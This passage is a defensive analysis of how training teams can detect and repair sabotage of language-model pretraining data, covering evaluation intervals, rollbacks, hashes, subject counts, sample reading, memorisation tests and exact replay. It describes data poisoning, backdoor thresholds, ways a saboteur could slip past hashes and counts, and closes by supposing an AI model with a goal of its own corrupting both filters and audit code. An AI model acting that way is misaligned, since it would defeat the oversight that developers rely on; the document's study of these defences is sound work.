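If each test is unlikely to detect the damage, merging several into one larger test shortens the delay before detection. Once a test is almost certain to detect the damage, adding questions is wasteful, and the team should test more often instead. The best choice here is a test with about an 80% chance of detecting the damage.

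A cumulative-sum chart changes the answer because it pools the small tests. With 250 new questions every 25 billion tokens, it would catch the same drop after about 260 billion tokens, sooner than any row of the table. Frequent small tests are fine as long as somebody adds up the results. Checkpoint noise is another reason to test often, because adding questions to each test doesn't reduce it.

Multiple-choice questions take too little computation to justify long intervals between evaluations. A suite of 50,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each takes about as much computation as training on 17 million tokens, so running it every 10 billion tokens would add less than 0.2% to the run. Tests in which the model writes long answers take more computation. In the first stage of post-training for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues spent 36 hours on training, then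 about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and choosing a checkpoint.

The tests also don't have to delay training. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes testing checkpoints on separate machines while training continued. During the SmolLM3 run, Hugging Face kept one spare machine ready in case one of the 48 in use failed, and used the spare for evaluations in the meantime.

### Intervals in practice

Few teams publish how often they test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the training of Steerling-8B, a model designed to be easier to interpret. The team saved a checkpoint and ran five benchmarks every 50 billion tokens of a 1.2-trillion-token run. That is 24 evaluations in about 21 days, or one every 21 hours. The run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so about 6,700 GPU-hours of training were at risk between evaluations.

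For other open models, the interval between saved checkpoints at least limits what anyone can test afterwards. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports this interval for SmolLM3, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports it for Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. Marin describes its practice for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Length (tokens) | Interval (tokens) | What happens at each interval | Number in the run |
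|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 4 billion | Published checkpoint | About 1,400 |
| Steerling-8B | 1.2 trillion | 50 billion | Checkpoint and five benchmarks | 24 |
| SmolLM3 | 11.1 trillion | 94 billion | Published checkpoint | About 118 |
| Marin 8B | 12.7 trillion | 84 to 336 billion | Permanent checkpoint | About 70 |
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | 210 billion | Published checkpoint | About 71 |

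The number of tokens between Marin's permanent checkpoints quadrupled as a side effect of training on more tokens per step. The team kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps while raising the tokens per step from 4 million to 12 million and then 16 million. It also saved temporary checkpoints much more often, but deleted them as new ones arrived. A team that sets its checkpoint interval in steps should also calculate it in tokens.

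Frequent evaluation is of little use if the tests are narrow. Steerling's five benchmarks covered school science, general knowledge and common sense, but not mathematics problems or programming. The team behind the Italian model in *EngGPT2* (2026) relied on MMLU during midtraining, running it on selected checkpoints. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the Ling 2.0 team kept only benchmarks whose scores were stable during training and agreed with results after post-training. The team rewrote the questions or prompts of the others to make their scores steadier, which is better for finding damage than dropping those benchmarks.

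OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't normally publish how often they test models during pretraining, which tests they run, or what results would trigger an investigation. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long sabotage would go undetected in the models that a hostile state would most want to damage. These companies may well test more often and more widely than the open projects, which have smaller budgets.

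#### Scores taken at a high learning rate

Mid-run tests understate what the model could do. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with separate models trained for 20 and 40 billion tokens in total. The checkpoints did worse on general tests and mathematics. The separate models had finished their learning-rate schedules, while the long run was still making large, noisy updates.

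One remedy is to lower the learning rate briefly, only to evaluate the model. Marin did this in the first part of its 8-billion-parameter run, lowering the rate for 1,000 steps out of every 10,000, and later for 2,000 out of every 20,000. Both schedules use a tenth of all steps to lower the rate, though those steps still train the model. After the switch to the longer schedule, held-out loss improved on most kinds of text but rose on several social-media sources. An alarm based on that rise would have been false, because it happened when some of the test texts ended with a space, which Marin's training texts did not, and the longer descent made the model more confident that no space should come.

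For Olmo 3's larger model, Ettinger and colleagues judged that such descents would take too much compute. Instead, they averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart and tested the result. The checkpoints span about 24 billion tokens, so averaging makes damage that has only just begun slightly harder to see, but this matters little when evaluations are 100 billion tokens apart.

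### The last stage of pretraining

A fixed evaluation interval works worst in midtraining, which is short. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens and then midtrained on only 100 billion, which took about a day and a half, including the final merging and tests. With a test every 100 billion tokens, the first midtraining result would arrive after midtraining had ended. SmolLM3 and Apertus had longer final stages. SmolLM3's lasted 1.1 trillion tokens and has 11 published checkpoints. Apertus lowered its learning rate over the last 1.5 trillion tokens and has seven published checkpoints from that period.

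Each token of data in this stage also has more effect. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores after each stage of training Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | Tokens | Mathematics in the data | Mathematics score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 6 trillion | None | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 6 to 8 trillion | 5% | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 8 to 10 trillion | About 10% | 7.3 | 16.8 |
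| 4, learning rate falling to zero | 10 to 11 trillion | 14% | 22.1 | 23.2 |

The last stage used 9% of the tokens but produced 78% of the total gain in mathematics and 45% of the gain in code. The average for knowledge and reasoning, which had been rising throughout training, rose only 2.8 points in that stage.

Factors other than timing also help explain the result. The team had saved its best mathematics data for the end, including a small amount of text derived from the training questions of GSM8K, one of the tests. The falling learning rate also helps on its own, and it is hard to tell from a score of 3% what the model had already learned in the earlier stages. Still, most of the visible skill came from data in the last eleventh of the run, so tampering there could do the most harm to the final score.

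Short trials with Olmo 3 support the same conclusion. To test a dataset, Ettinger and colleagues continued training from an existing checkpoint on 10 billion tokens, half from the dataset and half ordinary web text, while lowering the learning rate. In the trial of one mathematics dataset, the GSM8K score rose by 38.2 points. That trial used 5 billion tokens of the dataset, less than 0.1% of what the large model is pretrained on. The gain is measured from the score before the trial, so part of it comes from the lower learning rate. A trial of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts had a better control, a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, and the questions raised the MMLU score by 3 points.

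The effect isn't universal. *Apertus* (2025) reports that its 70-billion-parameter model showed no large jump in benchmark scores when the learning rate began to fall, unlike the 8-billion-parameter version. The team suspects the peak learning rate was too low and the model was still adapting to the previous data mixture.

It therefore makes sense to space the tests in the last stage by the share of that stage completed. Ten evaluations in Olmo 3's midtraining would mean one every 10 billion tokens, or roughly every three and a half hours. The team can also test before this stage begins. Ettinger and colleagues ran five major rounds of full 100-billion-token trials on candidate mixtures, then fine-tuned and tested the results. A team can learn from such trials what score to expect, so data that someone alters after the last trial should produce a visible shortfall. If the alteration came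 earlier, the trials contain it too and don't provide a clean baseline.

### Going back, starting again or adding the data later

#### Going back

The cleanest repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the damage and continue with sound data. This discards all training since that checkpoint: the training before the damage began, the training from then until detection, and any training that continued while the team investigated. With checkpoints every 100 billion tokens, the first part averages 50 billion tokens.

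Marin repeated midtraining for its 32-billion-parameter model after the GSM8K and shuffling faults. The abandoned attempt had used 1.074 trillion tokens, equal to a sixth of the 6.4 trillion in the finished model. The average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2, so the repetition improved more than arithmetic. Apertus wasted at most 2% of its run on a fault. Late in the run, the team switched to a less precise number format, which sped up training by 26%, but the loss rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens, so the team rolled back and returned to the old format.

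Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if the team has found the cause of the problem. In the third stage of SmolLM2's training, the loss jumped, and it jumped again after Ben Allal and colleagues rewound the run and skipped the data around the spike. They never found the cause, although most scores had recovered by the end of the stage.

#### Starting again

If the damage goes back to the first step, there is no clean checkpoint to return to. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens, and the restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as many as the main run. For less fundamental problems, Hugging Face recommends correcting the run as it continues. Restarting near the end to fix a missing subject would mean repeating almost the whole run, so most developers would first try to add the subject back.

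#### Adding the data later

SmolLM2 is a natural test of this repair, since it was trained without dedicated mathematics data for its first 6 trillion tokens. The team was saving its mathematics datasets for later because they were small. It couldn't afford several full runs, which cost around $250,000 each in computing, so it monitored the scores and adjusted the data mixture during training.

The first correction raised the mathematics score by only half a point. It added OpenWebMath, a 12-billion-token dataset, at 5% of the mixture for 2 trillion tokens, which meant about eight passes over the same text. Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that they needed larger and better datasets. They had meanwhile built FineMath, from web pages with worked reasoning, and Stack-Edu, from well-explained code. They added Stack-Edu after 8 trillion tokens of training and the best of the mathematics data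 after 10 trillion.

The finished SmolLM2 scored 31.1% on GSM8K, compared with 7.6% for Meta's slightly smaller Llama 3.2 1B and 61.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. A late repair can therefore produce a competitive model, but nobody trained a SmolLM2 with mathematics from the start for comparison, so it is unclear whether the delay caused any permanent loss.

Marin made a smaller repair to its 8-billion-parameter model after a first round of midtraining. With the learning rate already low, it added synthetic math data that it had previously left out. This raised the model's GSM8K score from 50.9% to 61.1%, but its score on harder competition problems rose by less than three points.

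*Bielik 11B v3*, however, reports that falling benchmark scores usually meant a fault in the data and were seldom reversible. This probably applies when training continues on the same data, whereas the SmolLM2 and Marin teams added what their data had lacked.

#### How much text it takes

Safety researchers have measured how quickly a model regains knowledge that someone deliberately kept from it, because they want this to be difficult. Fast recovery in these measurements is good news for a developer repairing a sabotaged model.

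Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) trained models of 113 million to about a billion parameters on educational web text, after filtering out the documents with the most medical content, which made up as much as 20% of all tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and counted the tokens it needed to match the PubMed loss of a model trained on the unfiltered text. They compared filtering alone with three stronger treatments. One removed medical text token by token, one tried to erase the knowledge after training, and their own method regularly pushed the model away from medical text during pretraining.

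| Treatment of the billion-parameter model | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then erasure after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The largest figure is only 0.010% of the tokens the model had been pretrained on. The same share of a 10-trillion-token run would be a billion tokens, which Olmo 3's larger model processed in roughly ten minutes of pretraining.

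That would be far too optimistic as a forecast. The measure is average loss on PubMed text, which a model can lower quickly by learning the style of biomedical papers. The comparison model had learned its medicine from web pages, without special practice in that style. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one after training on PubMed tokens equal to 0.08% of pretraining, eight times as many as it had needed to match the comparison model's loss. The models were also small, and each was pretrained only once. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were much harder to repair, and still showed substantial resistance after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about the removed biology.

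The difference between filtering and suppression grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold. But suppression requires changing the training code as well as the data. It also made the billion-parameter model worse at predicting the answers to biology questions, by about a seventh as much as for medicine, so testing a neighbouring subject might give the first warning.

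The amount of text needed is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from restoring lost facts, provided the developer still has a sound copy of that text. This is less certain for skills that build on one another. The experiments on restoring knowledge used medicine and biology, and SmolLM2's first attempt at mathematics shows that training on 100 billion tokens of the wrong text can achieve almost nothing.

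### How much delay a saboteur could impose

Olmo 3's larger model took about 45 days to pretrain, on 512 and later 1,024 GPUs. The table applies each delay to a run of that length and excludes investigation time.

| When the team notices | What it repeats | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| After 3.3% of the run | Training since the damage began | 1.5 days |
| After 10% of the run | Training since the damage began | 4.5 days |
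| At the end, with damage confined to midtraining | Midtraining | 1.5 days |
| At the end, with damage from the start that later data cannot repair | All of pretraining | 45 days |

Midtraining is easy to damage between tests, but the team can repeat it quickly if they have kept the checkpoint from just before it. The six-week loss happens only if a skill is missing from the first step onward, no alarm goes off during the whole run, and the repair doesn't work. A single act of sabotage would more plausibly cause a delay of days or a few weeks, at least with monitoring like that in the examples.

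The investigation could easily take longer than the retraining. A team that finds one altered dataset has to check what else the same person could have changed, and may not want to resume training until it has. If it resumes without finding that person, the sabotage can happen again, and damage to a second skill may take just as long to notice as damage to the first. False alarms also take time to investigate, so a saboteur might benefit just by making the team distrust its data.

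None of this would delay a rival for years, which is roughly what a state would want if it feared the rival was about to build a decisive AI. Such a state would do better if nobody noticed the damage, because the developer would then release the weak model or build on it, and the loss would last until the next model.

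## Checking the training data directly

A change that barely moves a test score can be obvious in the training data. If someone removes a subject that makes up 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token run, the count of tokens on that subject falls from 10 billion to zero, which is more than 7 million documents of ordinary length. The same removal changes the overall loss by less than the noise between runs, and a test of the subject may need several evaluations to show a clear shortfall.

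Counting documents also detects this kind of change quickly. The first billion tokens of a well-mixed run should include about 740 documents from the slice, typically varying by only about 27 by chance. If someone halves the slice, that count drops to about 370. The developer could see this after 0.01% of the run, long before the change could show up in any test. But counting only works if the developer keeps the right records and has some reason to trust them.

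### Signed lists of files

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. A developer can hash every file when it approves a dataset, then have someone digitally sign the list of hashes. Before training, software hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. Software can also build a tree by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole dataset. If one document among 332 million has changed, about 29 comparisons are enough to find it.

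The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber agency CISA recommend this kind of record in *AI Data Security* (2025), which they wrote with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The supplier signs the original data, and anyone who later changes it signs the change. The signatures go into a ledger that people can add to but not edit. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. Such a check would probably have caught the outdated dataset behind Marin's low GSM8K score.

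Hashes also help with some outside data. Some public datasets, mostly of images, are only lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy an expired address and put different content there. The guidance estimates that gaining enough control of such a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case would cost $60. If the list includes a hash of the original content, the download software can discard whatever no longer matches. The developer should count what it discards, because pages also change for innocent reasons and an obscure subject could lose much of its text this way.

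A dataset can match its published hash and still contain false text. If an attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, the snapshot's hash will be computed from the edited version. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security centre, warns in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries that hashes cannot reveal changes made before publication. Better records of a dataset's whole history were still in development when the centre updated the guidance in March 2026.

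Hashes also miss a change in the data mixture if the saboteur leaves the files alone and only makes the training software sample from them less often.

### Counts by source and subject

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, give the basic counts for the training data of an open model with 1.6 billion parameters.

| Source | Tokens | Documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 300.5 billion | 240.0 million | 66.7% |
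| Educational web pages | 59.8 billion | 59.5 million | 13.3% |
| Code | 54.2 billion | 27.4 million | 12.0% |
| Science and mathematics | 36.0 billion | 5.3 million | 8.0% |

Counting both tokens and documents is useful because the scientific and mathematical texts are long. They supply 8% of the tokens but only 1.6% of the documents, so counting documents alone would make their removal look minor.

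Totals for only four sources are far too coarse to reveal targeted degradation. A saboteur could remove every organic chemistry page from the general web collection and replace them with other pages without changing any of the four totals. The counts have to be broken down by subject, language and format, preferably using the same slices as the evaluation suite.

Counting documents by subject requires a classifier, which makes mistakes. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of chemistry documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of all others. If 0.1% of the documents are about chemistry, it flags about 5,900 in a million, most of them wrongly. After someone removes all the chemistry, it still flags about 5,000. That 15% fall is more than eight standard errors, so even a poor classifier would reveal the removal. But the false alarm rate depends on the other text, and if the replacement documents raise it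 from 0.5% to 0.59%, the fall disappears. Having people read a few hundred of the flagged documents would show whether the chemistry is missing.

The team then compares the counts with the approved mixture, but this comparison can miss a problem with an approved filter. If the filter removed most of the chemistry documents before the team set the mixture, the counts will still match. The team can catch this by counting each subject before and after every filter. A filter that removes 30% of all documents but 90% of those on one subject will then stand out, even if it was approved.

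Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every filter and transformation, and planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them. They also warn that an attacker could swap a filter for a worse one or tamper with the data used to train it. To detect the removal of useful data, a developer also needs to plant sound documents on valuable subjects and check that the filters let them through.

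### Reading samples

Counts and hashes cannot tell a correct chemistry text from a false one, so somebody has to read it. If a share $q$ of the documents in a slice is corrupt, the chance that a random sample of $m$ documents includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupt document, a reader must check 59 documents if 5% are corrupt and 299 if 1% are. That is manageable if the sample comes from the right part of the training data and the reader knows enough chemistry to notice the errors. Sampling the whole training set is much less promising. The medical poisoning study corrupted 0.001% of the tokens, and at that rate a reader would have to check about 300,000 documents.

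A language model can read far more. One as large as the model in training could read the entire 10-billion-token slice for about 0.03% of the cost of the run. The limit is accuracy, because a model that wrongly rejects 1% of sound documents will reject about 74,000 of the 7.4 million in the slice. Sending a sample of the rejected documents to an expert is better than deleting them all. Ordinary software can check some material, for example by running code or recalculating the answers to mathematics problems.

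Banerjee and Aarne call data auditing "significantly underdeveloped". They calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, enough would get through to plant a backdoor if an attacker poisoned 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set. This figure, like the 250-document result they based it on, applies to backdoors, not to damaging a skill. They think the responsible text should be easier to find when the defender already knows what bad behaviour to look for. A team whose chemistry score has come in low is in roughly that position, since it can confine its search to chemistry.

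The auditing methods they list are filtering, detecting hidden messages and tracing behaviour back to training examples. All of these are meant to find text that somebody added, and none would detect missing text.

Some of the official advice could make models worse at rare subjects. The NSA guidance suggests that developers using web text trust only content that appears on many sites, and that they remove statistical outliers before training. Both are reasonable precautions against planted text. But an obscure branch of chemistry may appear on only three websites and look like an outlier, so either rule, applied carelessly, would remove the text a model needs to learn it, just as a saboteur might. The agencies admit that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor", and they wrote mainly for organisations that use AI systems, not for those that train the largest ones.

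The guidance also has a rule of thumb for AI systems in use: slow changes in performance are probably natural drift, and abrupt ones are more likely an attack. This rule doesn't suit training, because a subject missing from the data produces a gap that opens slowly.

### What the model was actually fed

The stored data can be intact while the model trains on something different. When Hugging Face fine-tuned SmolLM3, a bug in the code that prepared the examples deleted the system messages. Checking hashes and counts of the stored files would not have revealed the bug, but converting a few training batches back into text and reading them should have.

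The training software should therefore log the tokens after all processing and record which of them the model is trained to predict. The second record is needed because one version of Rathi and Radford's medical filter left the medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. Storing every token of a 10-trillion-token run at four bytes each takes 40 terabytes, which is little for a developer training at that scale. Counting the logged tokens by subject reveals changes in sampling rates that counts of the stored files miss.

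Donaghy and colleagues need even less storage, because their software can reconstruct any batch. The order of the documents depends only on the list of files and the random seed. Changing the number of chips changes which chip handles a piece of text but not the order. To resume or replay a run, the software needs only a small record of the current position, including how many documents the run has used from each source.

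Developers need a separate log for post-training. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training datasets less carefully than web text, although these datasets are small enough for people to read much of them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the text itself, so the log has to include the tasks, answers and rewards.

### Testing a checkpoint against the stated data

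A training log can give a false record of the data used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to check the claim that a particular dataset produced a particular model. They intended the methods for a regulator or rival country checking a developer, but a developer could also use them to check its own staff.

Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Its loss on a document drops more when it trains on that document than when it trains on similar ones, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation of a document $d$ at checkpoint $W_i$ as

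$$\mathcal{M}(d,W_i) = \text{average held-out loss at } W_i - \text{loss on } d \text{ at } W_i.$$

If the model trained on the document between checkpoints $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$, the value should jump between the two.

To estimate how much of the stated data the model skipped, the tester ranks the held-out documents by the size of their jumps and notes the value below which the lowest tenth fall. The model has not trained on any of these documents. Among documents it has trained on, far fewer than a tenth should fall below the same line. The ratio

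$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of stated training documents below the line}}{\text{share of held-out documents below the line}}$$

is then a rough upper limit on the fraction that the model skipped. If 0.5% of the stated documents are below the line, compared with 10% of the held-out ones, $\lambda$ is 5%. If the model had skipped half of them, about 5.25% would be below the line and $\lambda$ would be about 53%.

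Choi and colleagues tried this on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 after secretly leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data between two checkpoints. With a 1% sample, the test distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training across 20 random seeds. It also worked on models with 410 million and a billion parameters, but not on one with 70 million. Checking a whole run this way would add about 1.3% to its computation.

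The slice in the opening example is 0.1% of the documents, one-fiftieth of a 5% omission. Skipping it would raise $\lambda$ from 5% to 5.1% in the calculation above. In a sample of 5,000 documents, the number below the line would rise from 25 to 25.5, which is too small a change to detect. Choi and colleagues say that a test that uses so little compute will almost certainly fail to detect a few missing documents.

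The test should work much better on one slice of the data at a time, although they did not try this. Of 500 chemistry documents listed in the log, two or three should fall below the line if the model trained on them, and about 50 if it trained on none of them. The comparison needs held-out chemistry documents, because other text may be easier or harder for the model to memorize.

Corrupted text is harder to catch because a false version of a document shares most of its wording with the true one, so the model may appear to remember the true one. In the smallest model, the test also got weaker towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell, which is a concern for midtraining. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, object that models may not always memorise recent data in this way.

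### Running part of the training again

The more direct check is to retrain from one saved checkpoint on the stated data and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the retrained weights and the reported ones, relative to how far the weights moved between the two checkpoints. Retraining exposed undeclared code amounting to 5% of the data in one stretch of GPT-2's training, and an undeclared addition of about 3% in a small Pythia model's training.

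Some tolerance is necessary because two honest runs rarely give identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different chips use different orders. These differences grow over many steps and could mask a small omission. Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the differences by having the trainer log some of its rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. Three types of graphics processor then produced identical weights, both for GPT-2 and for an image model with 23 million parameters. If the trainer and auditor get different results, they can quickly find the first step that differs by comparing hashes of their checkpoints in a tree.

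Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, did this for a much longer run in 2026. They fixed the order of every calculation and published a hash for each of the 80,957 steps of a 400-billion-token run, along with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary machine and check that the result is identical. Even one missing document changes the hash, so the size of an omission no longer matters. If someone had left chemistry out of the whole run but listed it in the log, replaying one or two steps would very likely reveal it. If only 1% of the steps were affected, replaying 299 randomly chosen steps would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

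On 48 graphics processors, the reproducible software was about five times slower than standard software, and nearly seven times slower with the hashes. At a fivefold slowdown, pretraining Olmo 3's larger model would take more than seven months instead of 45 days. A developer checking its own run may avoid some of this slowdown, since it can replay steps on the same type of hardware. Most software has a setting that gives repeatable results on one machine, though the developer would still have to fix the order in which the machines combine their results.

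Cryptographic proofs could in principle let an outsider check the training data without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers an auditor's questions about them. An auditor might ask for a count of tokens by subject. But the paper treats proofs of training as prototypes, and Srivastava and colleagues cite one that took 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 inputs to an image model. The newer *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles language models, but it proves only how well a fixed checkpoint performs on data the auditor chooses, and the proof does not cover the training data.

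The table matches the checks to the forms of damage.

| Check | Mixture shift | Removal | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | No, if only the sampling rates change | If it happens after signing | If it happens after signing |
| Counts of the tokens fed to the model | Yes | Yes, for subjects with their own count | No |
| Reading samples | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, if the reader can recognise the errors |
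| Memorisation test | Large departures from the log | Large departures from the log | Uncertain |
| Exact replay | Any departure from the log | Any departure from the log | Any departure from the log |

### Who keeps the records

Someone who controls the records can make them match the damaged data. A saboteur on the data team could remove the chemistry data before signing the data list. Every hash would then match, the counts would equal those in a mixture the saboteur had drafted, and an exact replay would reproduce the checkpoint. Even if nobody could edit the ledger, it would still contain the false entry.

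The NSA guidance calls for a ledger that keeps any single party from changing data undetected, so more than one party must hold it. The data team could prepare the files, someone else could approve the mixture, and a separate group could then hash and count the raw files with its own code. The training software would write its log to storage that the data team cannot alter. Banerjee and Aarne similarly recommend write-once storage, regular re-hashing, and approval by several people for changes to datasets and filters. They concede that such measures slow everyone down. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among teams, though this gives more power to the few people who understand the whole pipeline.

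Before the run, the data team can, with little effort, give the top hash and the approved counts to someone outside the team. Choi and colleagues go further and calculate the run's random seed from the hashes of all its documents. Changing one document then changes the order of the whole dataset, so nobody can invent a more respectable dataset afterwards and claim it produced the same checkpoints.

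The counts, like a reference run, need to be compared with something independent, such as counts by subject from an earlier project. If chemistry made up 0.1% of the last training set and almost none of this one, someone has to explain the drop, however good the paperwork is. ASD's ACSC warns that a comparison is worthless if the reference data are compromised too.

Separating teams on an organisation chart may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, so the people who keep the records should be able to refuse executives' requests. Similarly, if one AI model writes both the filters and the program that counts what they remove, a fault in that model, or a goal of its own, could affect both, even if separate teams are nominally in charge.
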